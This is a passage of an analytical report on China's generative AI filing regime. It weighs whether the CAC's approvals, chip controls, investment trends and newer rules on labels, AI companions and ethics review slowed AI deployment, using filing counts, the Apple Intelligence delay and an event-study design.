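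Many small companies have at least registered an algorithm in the older registry. Pi and colleagues found that 76% of the 3,787 organizations listed by November 2025 had a single entry. But registering is the easy part. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC does not publish failed filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many small developers gave up or never applied.

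Some companies can recover the cost, because many cities besides Shenzhen reward a completed filing with money, cheaper computing power or research funding. Local governments often attach other conditions, such as a minimum model size or a local office, and some make companies compete for the money. The smallest companies are therefore the least certain to get support. Even so, a state that wanted fewer chatbots would have little reason to pay companies for getting them approved.

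Demand for help with filing has created an industry. RealAI, a Chinese safety company, sells tests against deliberate attacks, content filters and monitoring after launch. Its competitor BotSmart offers explicit tests of "ideological alignment," and Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services. Most of this work concerns content, but the developer Zhipu AI has said it uses NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before launch. Filing should become cheaper for customers as these companies gain experience, though the companies also have a commercial interest in keeping the requirement.

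In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, said the agency would improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. One lawyer had told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and might reserve full review for riskier models. The CAC had also relaxed its reviews of data exports that spring, partly because of a similar backlog. This suggests that understaffing caused some of the delay, and that senior officials saw the cost to companies as a problem.

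### Registration or license?

A simple registration system lets a company go ahead once it has informed the government, while a licensing system requires it to get permission first. Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many AI companies only have to register. Sheehan writes that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding official acceptance until a model satisfied them.

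Sheehan's description fits filing better. Officials test the model first, and a company that does not complete the process may be unable to launch. According to Pi and colleagues, other penalties for not complying can include forced removals, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability. Some app stores also require a registration number before they list a new app.

Zhang's description fits both applications that call a filed model and the old algorithm registry. Her sources may have been describing one of these, or a time when the procedure was easier, since lawyers stressed to Bit Wise that it kept changing. The law still calls the process a filing, so her description is more reliable on its legal form than on how it works.

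If filing is a license in practice, the CAC can slow deployment whenever it wants without publishing a new rule. Outsiders cannot check whether it has used that power for delay, because an official who holds back a chatbot for political reasons can always say that its answers need more work.

### Apple's long wait

The clearest known case of a long delay involves an American company, Apple. It released the first features of Apple Intelligence, its AI software for tasks such as writing, translation and photo editing, outside China in late 2024. On December 1, 2026, the Chinese version was still in testing, with a public release due that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

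Apple first needed a Chinese partner because China restricts foreign AI (ChinaTechNews, *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026). Apple and Alibaba announced a deal in February 2025, but the Financial Times reported that their applications had stalled at the CAC by June. Two anonymous sources told the newspaper that growing tension between China and the United States was to blame (The Standard, *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*). Another source said reviews of all deals with American companies were taking longer, especially in AI. It was unclear whether Beijing wanted a bargaining chip or was just examining American companies more closely (iDrop News, *US-China Trade War is Holding Back Apple Intelligence in China*).

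The deal also faced pressure from Washington. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) cites a New York Times report that the White House and congressional officials were examining the deal, so Apple may have had its own reasons to move carefully.

On March 31, 2026, Apple Intelligence briefly appeared on some iPhones in mainland China. Apple withdrew it and blamed a software glitch, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). The CAC cleared Apple Intelligence on July 15, together with services from Samsung and five Chinese phone makers, including Huawei and Xiaomi. These were the first AI services designed for smartphones that the CAC had approved, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

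Apple then needed the industry ministry to update its phones' network licenses. The ministry published the updated records in October, and Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, announced the approval a day later, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reports that the first release will have about 18 features, but not the new AI version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

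The total wait was about 25 months. A routine filing takes two to five months, at most a fifth of that. The CAC had the applications for more than a year, at least seven months longer than the slowest routine review, so something other than routine review must explain the difference.

The most direct evidence points to trade politics, although it comes from anonymous sources and dates from a year before the approval. The product's novelty could also explain part of the delay. The national standard's rules for models on phones took effect only in November 2025, and the CAC cleared the first seven phone services on the same day, so it may have been working out how to handle all of them. Samsung's case could help separate these explanations because Samsung is South Korean. If it waited as long as Apple, tension with Washington would explain less of Apple's delay.

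Protecting domestic companies probably mattered most at the beginning. The restrictions on foreign AI gave Alibaba a valuable customer and delayed Apple while it looked for a partner. Chinese phone makers would have benefited from Apple's long wait if they were already selling phones with similar features, but the approval itself gave them no head start, since Apple was approved on the same day they were.

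Abiri and Huang gave no example of officials holding back a service that already met the content standards. Apple Intelligence may be an example. Its Chinese version relies on Qwen, whose filing number appears to date from September 2023. But Chinese users could already get Qwen from Alibaba, so delaying Apple's version did little to keep AI from the public.

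## Deployment from August 2023 to October 2026

Between August 2024 and June 2026, while Apple was waiting for approval, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cleared 800 other services. By October 31, 2026, the total number of cleared services had reached 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices on filings. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that use an already filed model.

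| Period | Services filed | Filed per month | Total filed | Applications registered | Registered per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 15 to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 | None reported | None reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 | 9 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 330 | 28 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 520 | 52 |

The 2023 figure comes from a later CAC report, which China Daily reporter Cui (2025) summarized in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (MLex, 2025) gives the 2024 figures. The 2025 figures come from *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), a statistical report by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet use. The 2026 figures are the latest totals minus the totals at the end of 2025.

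Sources disagree about when the count of 748 filings begins. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) dates them "from April 2024," but the yearly figures of 64, 238 and 446 add up to 748, so the total includes 2023. The mistake probably comes from the CAC's first public list of filed services, which appeared on April 2, 2024, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). Before that, outsiders had to rely on companies' announcements and press reports. This may be why The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* reported only a little over 40 approvals in the first six months, fewer than the CAC later gave for December 2023. The registration total does start in 2024, since 105 and 330 add up to the 435 registrations reported by the end of 2025.

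The CAC apparently never subtracts closed services from its total, since the total in each 2026 notice rises by exactly the number of new filings. The 1,245 services are therefore all those that have ever completed a filing, and some have probably shut down.

Clearances varied widely around the monthly averages. The CAC cleared 137 services in the last two months of 2025, judging by the total of 611 on November 1 in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). It cleared only 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and then 72, 120, 124 and 133 in the next four two-month periods. Early 2025 was slow too, with 44 filings in three months. The Lunar New Year holiday or a rush to finish cases by December could explain the pattern.

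The 2026 figures cover only January to October, so they are best compared with the same months of 2025, when the CAC cleared 309 services, or about 31 a month. The pace rose by about 61% in a year.

The monthly rate of clearances had also risen in 2024, around the time the CAC's head promised to improve the procedure. The CAC cleared 16 to 18 services a month before August 2024 and 23 to 29 a month afterward, depending on which day in August its total of 188 refers to. The promise may explain the increase, but so could another year-end rush.

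Registrations grew even faster than filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC cleared 133 services. More and more companies are using the lighter registration process and building on a model that has already been cleared.

### The wait before August 31, 2023

Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to everyone on August 31, 168 days later. SenseTime and two startups, Baichuan and Zhipu AI, launched chatbots the same day, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023). Alibaba had completed its filing but was still waiting to launch.

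The Interim Measures had been in force for only 16 days by then, so they can't account for most of Baidu's wait. But officials were already restricting launches before the Measures took effect. Reuters reports that they had allowed companies to run only small public tests. Companies began to widen their tests once the Measures were in force, so in this respect the Measures ended an unpublished restriction.

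Officials held Ernie Bot back for at most 168 days. Baidu might have limited it to invited users for part of that time anyway, to correct mistakes or find enough computing power. If Baidu would have chosen one to two months of limited testing, officials delayed the public launch by roughly three and a half to four and a half months. The delay was shorter for companies whose chatbots were ready later.

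The public had some access to the technology before regulators approved it. Baidu built Ernie into its search engine and other products while it waited, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). Companies could also sell AI products to businesses without prior approval.

Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8% on news of the approvals, which an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies called "a positive surprise," according to The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023). Reuters described the approvals as widely anticipated, so the surprise may have been that they came so soon.

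A delay of about four months is equally consistent with an attempt to slow deployment and with caution, since the CAC was still writing the rules for most of that time.

### From 249 million users to more than 700 million

CNNIC estimates that 602 million people in China were using generative AI by December 2025, up 141.7% from 249 million a year earlier. The newest official figure is more than 700 million at the end of June 2026, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product in the previous six months.

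The CAC reported more than 600 million registered users at the end of 2024, according to CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million* (2025). A person with accounts on three services probably counts three times in that figure but only once in CNNIC's survey, so comparing it with CNNIC's 602 million for December 2025 would probably understate the growth in use.

About three quarters of the growth in users in 2025 came in the first half of the year, when the total reached 515 million. The CAC cleared few services in the first three months of that year, but DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. One very good free chatbot can probably increase public use more than a hundred minor ones, so the number of filings is a poor guide to how many people use AI.

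Most of this use is still light. People who used AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes in them in December 2025, or less than five minutes a day. A survey that CNNIC cites found that the share of Chinese industrial companies using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025.

According to CNNIC's survey, 41.4% of generative AI users were using assistants built into their phones or other mobile devices in December 2025, seven months before the CAC cleared the first AI services designed for smartphones. Chinese phone makers were therefore probably selling comparable features during Apple's long wait to offer its own.

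TechNode (2025) reports that more than 90% of users relied mainly on Chinese models in mid-2025. CNNIC presents the spread of chatbots by then as an achievement, though it would have been a failure if the government had been trying to keep them from the public.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models range from three to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match the scores of closed models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177.

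A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months. He cites export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

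*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in a state-owned newspaper, puts the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. That figure is compatible with a lag of several months, because percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 99% of a test's questions correctly and another answers 96%, their scores differ by about 3%, but the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes.

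Chinese models are also popular abroad. The top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Williams argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026) that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to China's cheaper, open models.

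A lag of a few months is hard to attribute to regulation, because Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips. The release of open weights is better evidence of what the government wants. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor the CAC can recall it, and competitors can study and build on it. A government that wanted slower progress would therefore have good reason to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. A government concerned with censorship would have less reason to stop them, because a chatbot that runs on such a model and could influence public opinion still needs a filing before it opens to the public in China.

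### What the filing counts leave out

Several leading applications had more than 30 million daily users at the end of 2024, but each filing counts once, even if the service has no users. Some companies may also file mainly to collect the rewards that many cities offer, which would inflate the total.

Chinese developers had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). By then, the CAC had cleared only about 490 services. Officials did not necessarily block the rest, since the CAC's figure counts services rather than models, and many of the models may have been for exempt uses, such as research or internal work.

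The CAC's list leaves out applications that companies withdrew or never made, as well as the chatbot apps that Apple removed on July 31, 2023. According to the removal notice, which Han Kun quotes, the apps lacked a license required under the older deep synthesis rules.

Without the number of applications, we can't tell whether the approval rate rose or fell, even if the number of approvals increased. For example, if companies had submitted 300 applications in 2024 and 900 in 2025, the share that the CAC approved would have dropped from 79% to 50%, although the number of approvals nearly doubled.

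The waiting time is just as hard to infer from the published totals. If the CAC clears 50 services a month, about 200 would be in the queue if each waits four months, and about 600 if each waits a year. The totals would rise by 50 a month in both cases.

The totals also don't measure what companies gave up to get approval. DW's *China* (2023) reported that the first public chatbots would be heavily censored on certain topics. A developer may also have made its chatbot duller on harmless subjects or dropped a feature that officials might question. The limit on refusing harmless questions should restrain this, but it covers only a few subjects and can't measure the quality of an answer.

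It is hardest to know how quickly generative AI would have spread without the rules. China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025. It might have had 600 million if Ernie Bot had opened to the public in the spring of 2023 and startups had faced no review, or fewer than 515 million if a scandal over an unfiltered chatbot had led to a harsher crackdown.

The growth in filings is still evidence against a slowdown of deployment, but it is weaker than the evidence supposed in the first section's illustrative calculation. There, approvals became much faster, which lowered the probability of such a slowdown from 53% to about 33%. The CAC's figures establish only that the number of approvals grew. If that growth had a probability of 0.4 under a deployment slowdown and 0.7 under caution, the probability of a slowdown falls from 53% to about 39%.

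### Dates, refusals and release gaps

The CAC's list gives each service's model name, company, region and filing number, but not the date the company applied. Adding that date would show how long approval takes and whether the wait has become shorter.

Test results would make the dates much more useful. If chatbots that passed on the first attempt got through quickly and the others waited, content would explain most of the delay. Long waits regardless of test results would fit either a deliberate slowdown or a staff shortage. Telling these apart would require knowing whether waits fell when the CAC hired more reviewers. Figures on refusals and withdrawals would also help, especially if they included the reasons.

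Researchers could collect some evidence without the CAC's help. When a Chinese company releases the same model abroad and at home, they could compare the two public release dates. A gap of several months, rather than a few days, would suggest that filing substantially delays new versions. But companies sometimes launch abroad first for commercial reasons, so the time between a model's first sale to businesses in China and its public launch there might give a better, though still rough, estimate of the delay.

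## Investment, chips and the effect of regulation

In 2017, Chinese companies received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI startups, and American companies 38%. In 2025, Chinese companies received 3.6% of private AI investment worldwide, $12.4 billion out of $344.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Interim Measures took effect between those two dates, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the fall.

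But a country's share can fall while its investment grows. Private AI investment in China rose by 32% in 2025, but American investment rose by 160%, which pushed China's share down from about 6.2% to 3.6%. The 2017 and 2025 shares also come from different data sets, and neither includes what large Chinese companies spend on their own data centers.

Singer and Sheehan report that venture funding for Chinese AI startups was nearly 50% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. If that figure is comparable with Stanford HAI's, and if funding was spread evenly over 2024, investors put in about 60% more in the last nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The Interim Measures were in force throughout, so on their own they cannot explain why funding fell and then recovered so quickly.

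### Private, corporate and state money

In the first half of 2026, Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion), more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Venture investor Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital said investors used to negotiate terms fairly easily, but startups now quote them a price that depends on whether they sign within three days, seven days or a month. In October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). That round would nearly equal all the private AI investment Stanford HAI counted in China in 2025.

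Over the first three quarters of 2026, investment in AI and robotics rose by 212% to more than 400 billion yuan, according to TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%*. Equity investment across all Chinese industries rose by 27.5% to 936 billion yuan, so investment outside AI and robotics must have fallen by more than a tenth.

Investment clearly grew, but the size of the boom is uncertain because amounts from different data providers are hard to compare. ChinAI's newsletter issue *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups* translated an article claiming that Chinese AI companies had raised $82 billion in the first half of 2025, but added a correction because CB Insights, the data company the article cited, had counted only $1.9 billion. ITjuzi, the provider behind Yicai Global's figure, had counted 45 billion yuan ($6.3 billion) by late September 2025. A jump from 45 billion yuan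 in nearly nine months to 300 billion in six months is much faster than 212% growth, so ITjuzi may have revised its count.

Chinese AI startups are also listing on the stock market early. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), a summary of an opinion article, attributes this to a shortage of private capital. Peng reports that a $1 billion listing of the video generator Kling was under consideration. By contrast, the state barred tutoring companies from raising money this way in 2021.

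China's market regulator counted 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. By contrast, new tutoring company registrations halved within four months of the crackdown on that industry. But registering a company is cheap, and Stanford HAI found only 161 newly funded Chinese AI companies in all of 2025.

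Large companies pay for much of China's computing capacity out of their own budgets. Alibaba's capital spending came to more than 118 billion yuan (about $18 billion) from April to September 2026, according to Rao's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Alibaba attributed the growth in spending to more computing capacity, more expensive chip components and extra processors for AI agents. Its six-month total exceeded Stanford HAI's 2025 figure for all private investment, though some of the money may not have gone to AI. Alibaba had planned to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. At this pace, it would spend that amount in about 19 months. It kept spending even as its quarterly profit fell 76%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026).

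State money mostly comes through government guidance funds, which are supposed to earn a return while investing in industries the government wants to develop. Over two decades these funds have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all industries, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they had put $184 billion into AI companies by 2023. Its own total for private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion. American private investment over that period was 5.7 times China's private total, but only about 2.4 times the two Chinese figures combined. The years don't match exactly, and the American total includes no government money, but the private figures alone clearly understate Chinese investment.

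### American limits on chips

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. Singer and Sheehan judge that the early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed weaker ones it could still sell them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these, the H800. But nobody knew in late 2022 that the effect would be modest, so the controls may have frightened investors before many companies ran short of chips.

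Chinese developers adapted to American technology restrictions. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers copied the code of language-model projects to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that need less computing power. Jin and colleagues treat this as an association, since Chinese policy had favored open-source software for years and the technology was changing anyway.

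Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting advanced chips abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Trump administration announced rules against this. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) describes the rules as already restricting access, but *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls them a draft.

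Companies reacted within days. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would now take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, forecast cloud growth of 30% to 45% for the following year, down from 53% in the latest quarter. Caixin reports that Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, and that it expects its own chip division to supply most of its additional AI computing power after 2027.

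Lau's statement is unusually direct evidence that an American policy will slow the development of a Chinese model. The Interim Measures exempt unreleased research, and CAC paperwork doesn't use up chips. But executives can criticize Washington much more safely than their own regulator, so their public complaints are a poor guide to how the two burdens compare.

### Which explanation fits the funding figures?

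At least six things could have held back private investment in Chinese AI. Each should have affected certain companies at certain times.

| Possible cause | When | Companies it should hurt most | Fit with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Developers of public chatbots | Poor on timing: funding boomed while they stayed in force |
| US chip controls | Since October 2022, with later tightening | Companies training large models | Partial: a real constraint, but investment still boomed in 2026 |
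| US limits on investing in China | Ordered in August 2023, in force since January 2025 | Startups that rely on American investors | Good for the fall in early 2025 |
| Technology crackdown | 2020 to 2022 | Consumer internet companies | Could explain lasting caution, but not a new fall in 2025 |
| Weak economy | Since 2022 | Startups in every industry | Fits until 2025, but not the gap between AI and other industries in 2026 |
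| Low revenue from Chinese customers | Throughout | Software startups | Good on which companies suffered, poor on timing |

The effects of the American investment limits are hard to separate from those of the Interim Measures. President Biden ordered the limits on August 9, 2023, six days before the Chinese rules took effect, so either could explain a fall in funding that autumn. The detailed Treasury rules took effect on January 2, 2025, at the start of the quarter in which funding fell by nearly half. Singer and Sheehan write that many Chinese AI companies have struggled to raise capital without American investors. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing startups that had raised dollars with startups that had raised yuan. Chinese regulation would affect both groups, while the American limits should mainly hurt the startups that had raised dollars.

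ChinAI's article, based on interviews with twelve developers, seven investors and five organizers of AI communities, emphasizes the difficulty of earning revenue in China. Chinese businesses are reluctant to buy AI software because labor is cheap and many of them still do much of their work without computers. Their procurement budgets average about a tenth of those of North American businesses. Chinese consumers don't want to pay either, and Kling earned 70% of its revenue abroad. One developer advised launching overseas because "launching products domestically is a loss-making endeavor."

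The interviewees were much more hopeful about AI hardware, and investors had been moving toward it. The interviewees attributed this shift to customers and to China's strength in manufacturing, though the Interim Measures could produce the same shift, since censorship is usually less of a risk for a robot maker than for a chatbot company. Low revenue alone cannot explain when funding fell and recovered, because Chinese customers were reluctant to pay at both times. But it probably made startups more dependent on outside money, and therefore more vulnerable when American investors left.

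The weak economy was a more convincing explanation for low investment in AI before 2026. Foreign investment in China turned negative in 2023, so investors' caution went well beyond AI. By 2026, investors were putting large sums into AI while cutting back elsewhere.

The Interim Measures could still have harmed China's AI industry. Investors might have put more into AI without them, and some startups may have failed before the boom began because they had to wait for approval. But the funding figures are weak evidence of such harm, because every major rise or fall in them has a stronger explanation that fits the timing better.

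### Vouchers and AI Plus

While the CAC was examining chatbots, other parts of the state were paying companies to build and use AI. *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for applications from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, describes three kinds of voucher the city offers. Computing vouchers help companies rent processors to develop or run models, model vouchers help them pay for someone else's model, and data vouchers help them buy training data. To qualify, companies must buy from unaffiliated sellers.

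Shanghai plans four rounds of applications in 2026, open to companies in fields from finance and medicine to self-driving cars, and to one-person startups. Applicants for computing vouchers have to submit logs of how they used the processors, and the sample log consists mostly of training runs. The sample audit lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American export controls restrict, alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The city is evidently willing to subsidize training on any chips its companies can get.

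The commission presents the vouchers as a way to carry out AI Plus, the national program to spread AI through the economy. Chinese leaders announced it in late 2024. In mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan still considered it more of a rallying cry than a detailed plan, but local officials had already set targets based on it. Liaoning, a northeastern province with a lot of heavy industry, for example, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Later in 2025, the government issued formal guidelines for AI Plus. Jin and colleagues quote the guidelines as calling for "a thriving open-source ecosystem."

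State support does not always reach the companies that need it most. China Money Network reports that government funds favor later-stage startups. Singer and Sheehan note that local governments are promoting DeepSeek's models despite having enormous debts.

The CAC could have been deliberately slowing AI while Shanghai funded it. Agencies sometimes work against each other, and a city official who wants a local AI industry has no reason to share the CAC's aims.

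Computing and data vouchers support AI development, so they are strong evidence against a national policy of slowing it. Model vouchers are weaker evidence because they mostly support the use of AI inside businesses. A government could fund that and still want to keep chatbots from the public, although this combination would be odd because the same companies often supply both businesses and the public.

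A deliberate slowdown would have been harder to hide after 2023, because a rule meant to slow AI would have had to pass a review designed to catch rules that hurt growth. According to Singer and Sheehan, the NDRC gained influence partly through this new kind of review, which assesses the likely economic effects of proposed regulations, especially on business confidence. But AI Plus and the 2026 vouchers came later than the Interim Measures, so they are better evidence of current policy than of what officials wanted in 2023.

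### What Italy's ChatGPT ban did to share prices

To isolate a regulation's effect, researchers need to compare companies it affected with similar companies it didn't. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

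Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a good natural experiment because it came without warning, after many Italians had started using ChatGPT, and because the authority acted for privacy reasons rather than economic ones. Bertomeu and colleagues ranked companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist. They compared the most exposed Italian companies with the least exposed, and with companies elsewhere in Europe in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. During the ban, the shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse.

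A cruder comparison of high- and low-exposure industries showed a loss of 1.5% over three days and 5.5% over the whole ban. To check that exposed companies weren't just more sensitive to bad news about Italy, Bertomeu and colleagues repeated the test around August 2022, when the credit-rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. They found no similar gap. Smaller and newer companies lost more from the ban.

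A 9% loss seems too large for one month without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, a whole month's profit is only about 0.6% of its value. Investors may have feared future restrictions, which would fit the finding that the exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Some of the gap could also be chance or other news. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change, perhaps because large listed companies gained from the damage to smaller rivals.

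### The same test for China

A Chinese version could use two dates: April 11, 2023, when the CAC published its strict draft, and July 13, when the government published the milder final rules. The companies most affected would be listed developers of public chatbots, such as Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime. They could be compared with Chinese technology companies of similar size that sold nothing the rules covered, to remove the effect of news about the Chinese economy. They could also be compared with AI companies in South Korea or Taiwan, to remove the effect of worldwide news about AI.

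For each company, researchers would calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the general market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from trading before the event, often over several months. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls 1% on the day of the draft, the company's shares would be expected to fall 1.2%. If they fall 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. Adding up three days of abnormal returns allows for leaks and slow reactions. The estimated effect is the difference between the average for chatbot developers and the average for the comparison group.

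If investors feared the draft, the companies whose shares fell most in April should have gained most in July. A fall in April with no recovery in July would suggest that something else had moved the shares.

Random price movements would make an effect very hard to detect with so few listed developers. Suppose that each share's abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day, or about 5.2% over three days. With 25 independent companies, an average effect of about 2% would be distinguishable from random movement. But AI shares tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between their abnormal returns were 0.3, the effect would have to be nearly 6%.

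Other news would also interfere with measuring how share prices reacted to the rules. Alibaba unveiled its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, on April 11, the same day the draft came out. Premier Li Qiang met internet companies the day before the final rules appeared. Enthusiasm about ChatGPT had been driving AI shares for months, which would distort the estimates of α and β.

Investors also had three months to guess what the final text would say. If softer rules would add 6% to a company's value and investors already thought them two-thirds likely, its shares would rise only 2% on the news. Startups such as Zhipu AI and Baichuan had no public share price in 2023, and if the evidence from Italy applies to China, small companies had the most to lose from strict rules. Baidu's shares might have risen if strict rules had kept such rivals out.

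Even if researchers overcame these problems and found a clear fall in share prices in April, they would have measured only how much investors expected the draft to cost. Baidu's shareholders would have lost the same amount whether the CAC wanted a delay or merely tolerated one.

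## 2025 and 2026: new controls after DeepSeek's success

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Interim Measures had been in force for 17 months. R1 performed about as well as the most advanced American models, although ChinaTalk and Toner had both warned that rules of this kind could hold China back. According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders seem to have been surprised themselves, and they soon invited leading AI figures to high-level Party meetings.

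R1 disproved the strongest version of that warning, that a country which censors its chatbots can't build a frontier model. A developer can train a model first, then fine-tune it or filter its answers to avoid forbidden subjects. A weaker version, that the rules delayed China by some months or left it with fewer companies, could still be true, because nobody can observe when R1 would have appeared without them. Toner's forecast was never really tested, because it concerned the data guarantee that the agencies dropped from the draft. Singer and Sheehan reported in mid-2025 that a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model.

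R1 also weakened an argument against regulation. In 2023, opponents of strict rules could argue that China was too far behind to risk them. By 2025, a Chinese company had built a frontier model under the existing rules, so officials could reasonably conclude that a few more rules would do little harm. If they wanted to slow AI development, they had a good opportunity to start then.

### Labels, companions and research ethics

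In March 2025, regulators adopted the first new rules after R1, which cover the labeling of AI-generated content and took effect that September. Companies that offer AI generation must mark the output visibly and embed the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute such content must check, when they review an app, whether it generates content and whether its labels are complete, according to a 2026 overview by Han Kun. These rules apply to finished output, not to the training of models. The idea of labeling predates R1, and Sheehan traces it to the CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

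The newer rules on human-like AI cover services, such as AI companions and virtual partners, that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and conversational style to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They don't cover customer service bots or office assistants. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. The final text was out by April 2026 and took effect in July.

A provider must submit a security assessment to the provincial CAC office when it launches such a service or changes it substantially, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider must remind users that they are talking to a machine. It may not design the product to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent.

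Regulators seem to have loosened one part of the draft and tightened another. The draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide, but Han Kun's summary of the final text mentions only offering help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have allowed emotional companions for minors with a guardian's consent, whereas the final text bans virtual intimate relationships for minors. That restriction is deliberate, because regulators would consider a popular virtual girlfriend for 15-year-olds a failure even if the software worked as intended. But the ban covers only one product for one age group, and companies can still train any model they like.

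Laboratories face more from a third measure, the trial rules on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026. These apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI research or development in China, whether or not they release anything. Institutions covered by the rules must set up an ethics committee to review their projects and report to a national platform every year. Outside experts must also examine three kinds of project:

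- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's emotions or health
- models capable of steering public opinion
- highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive uses

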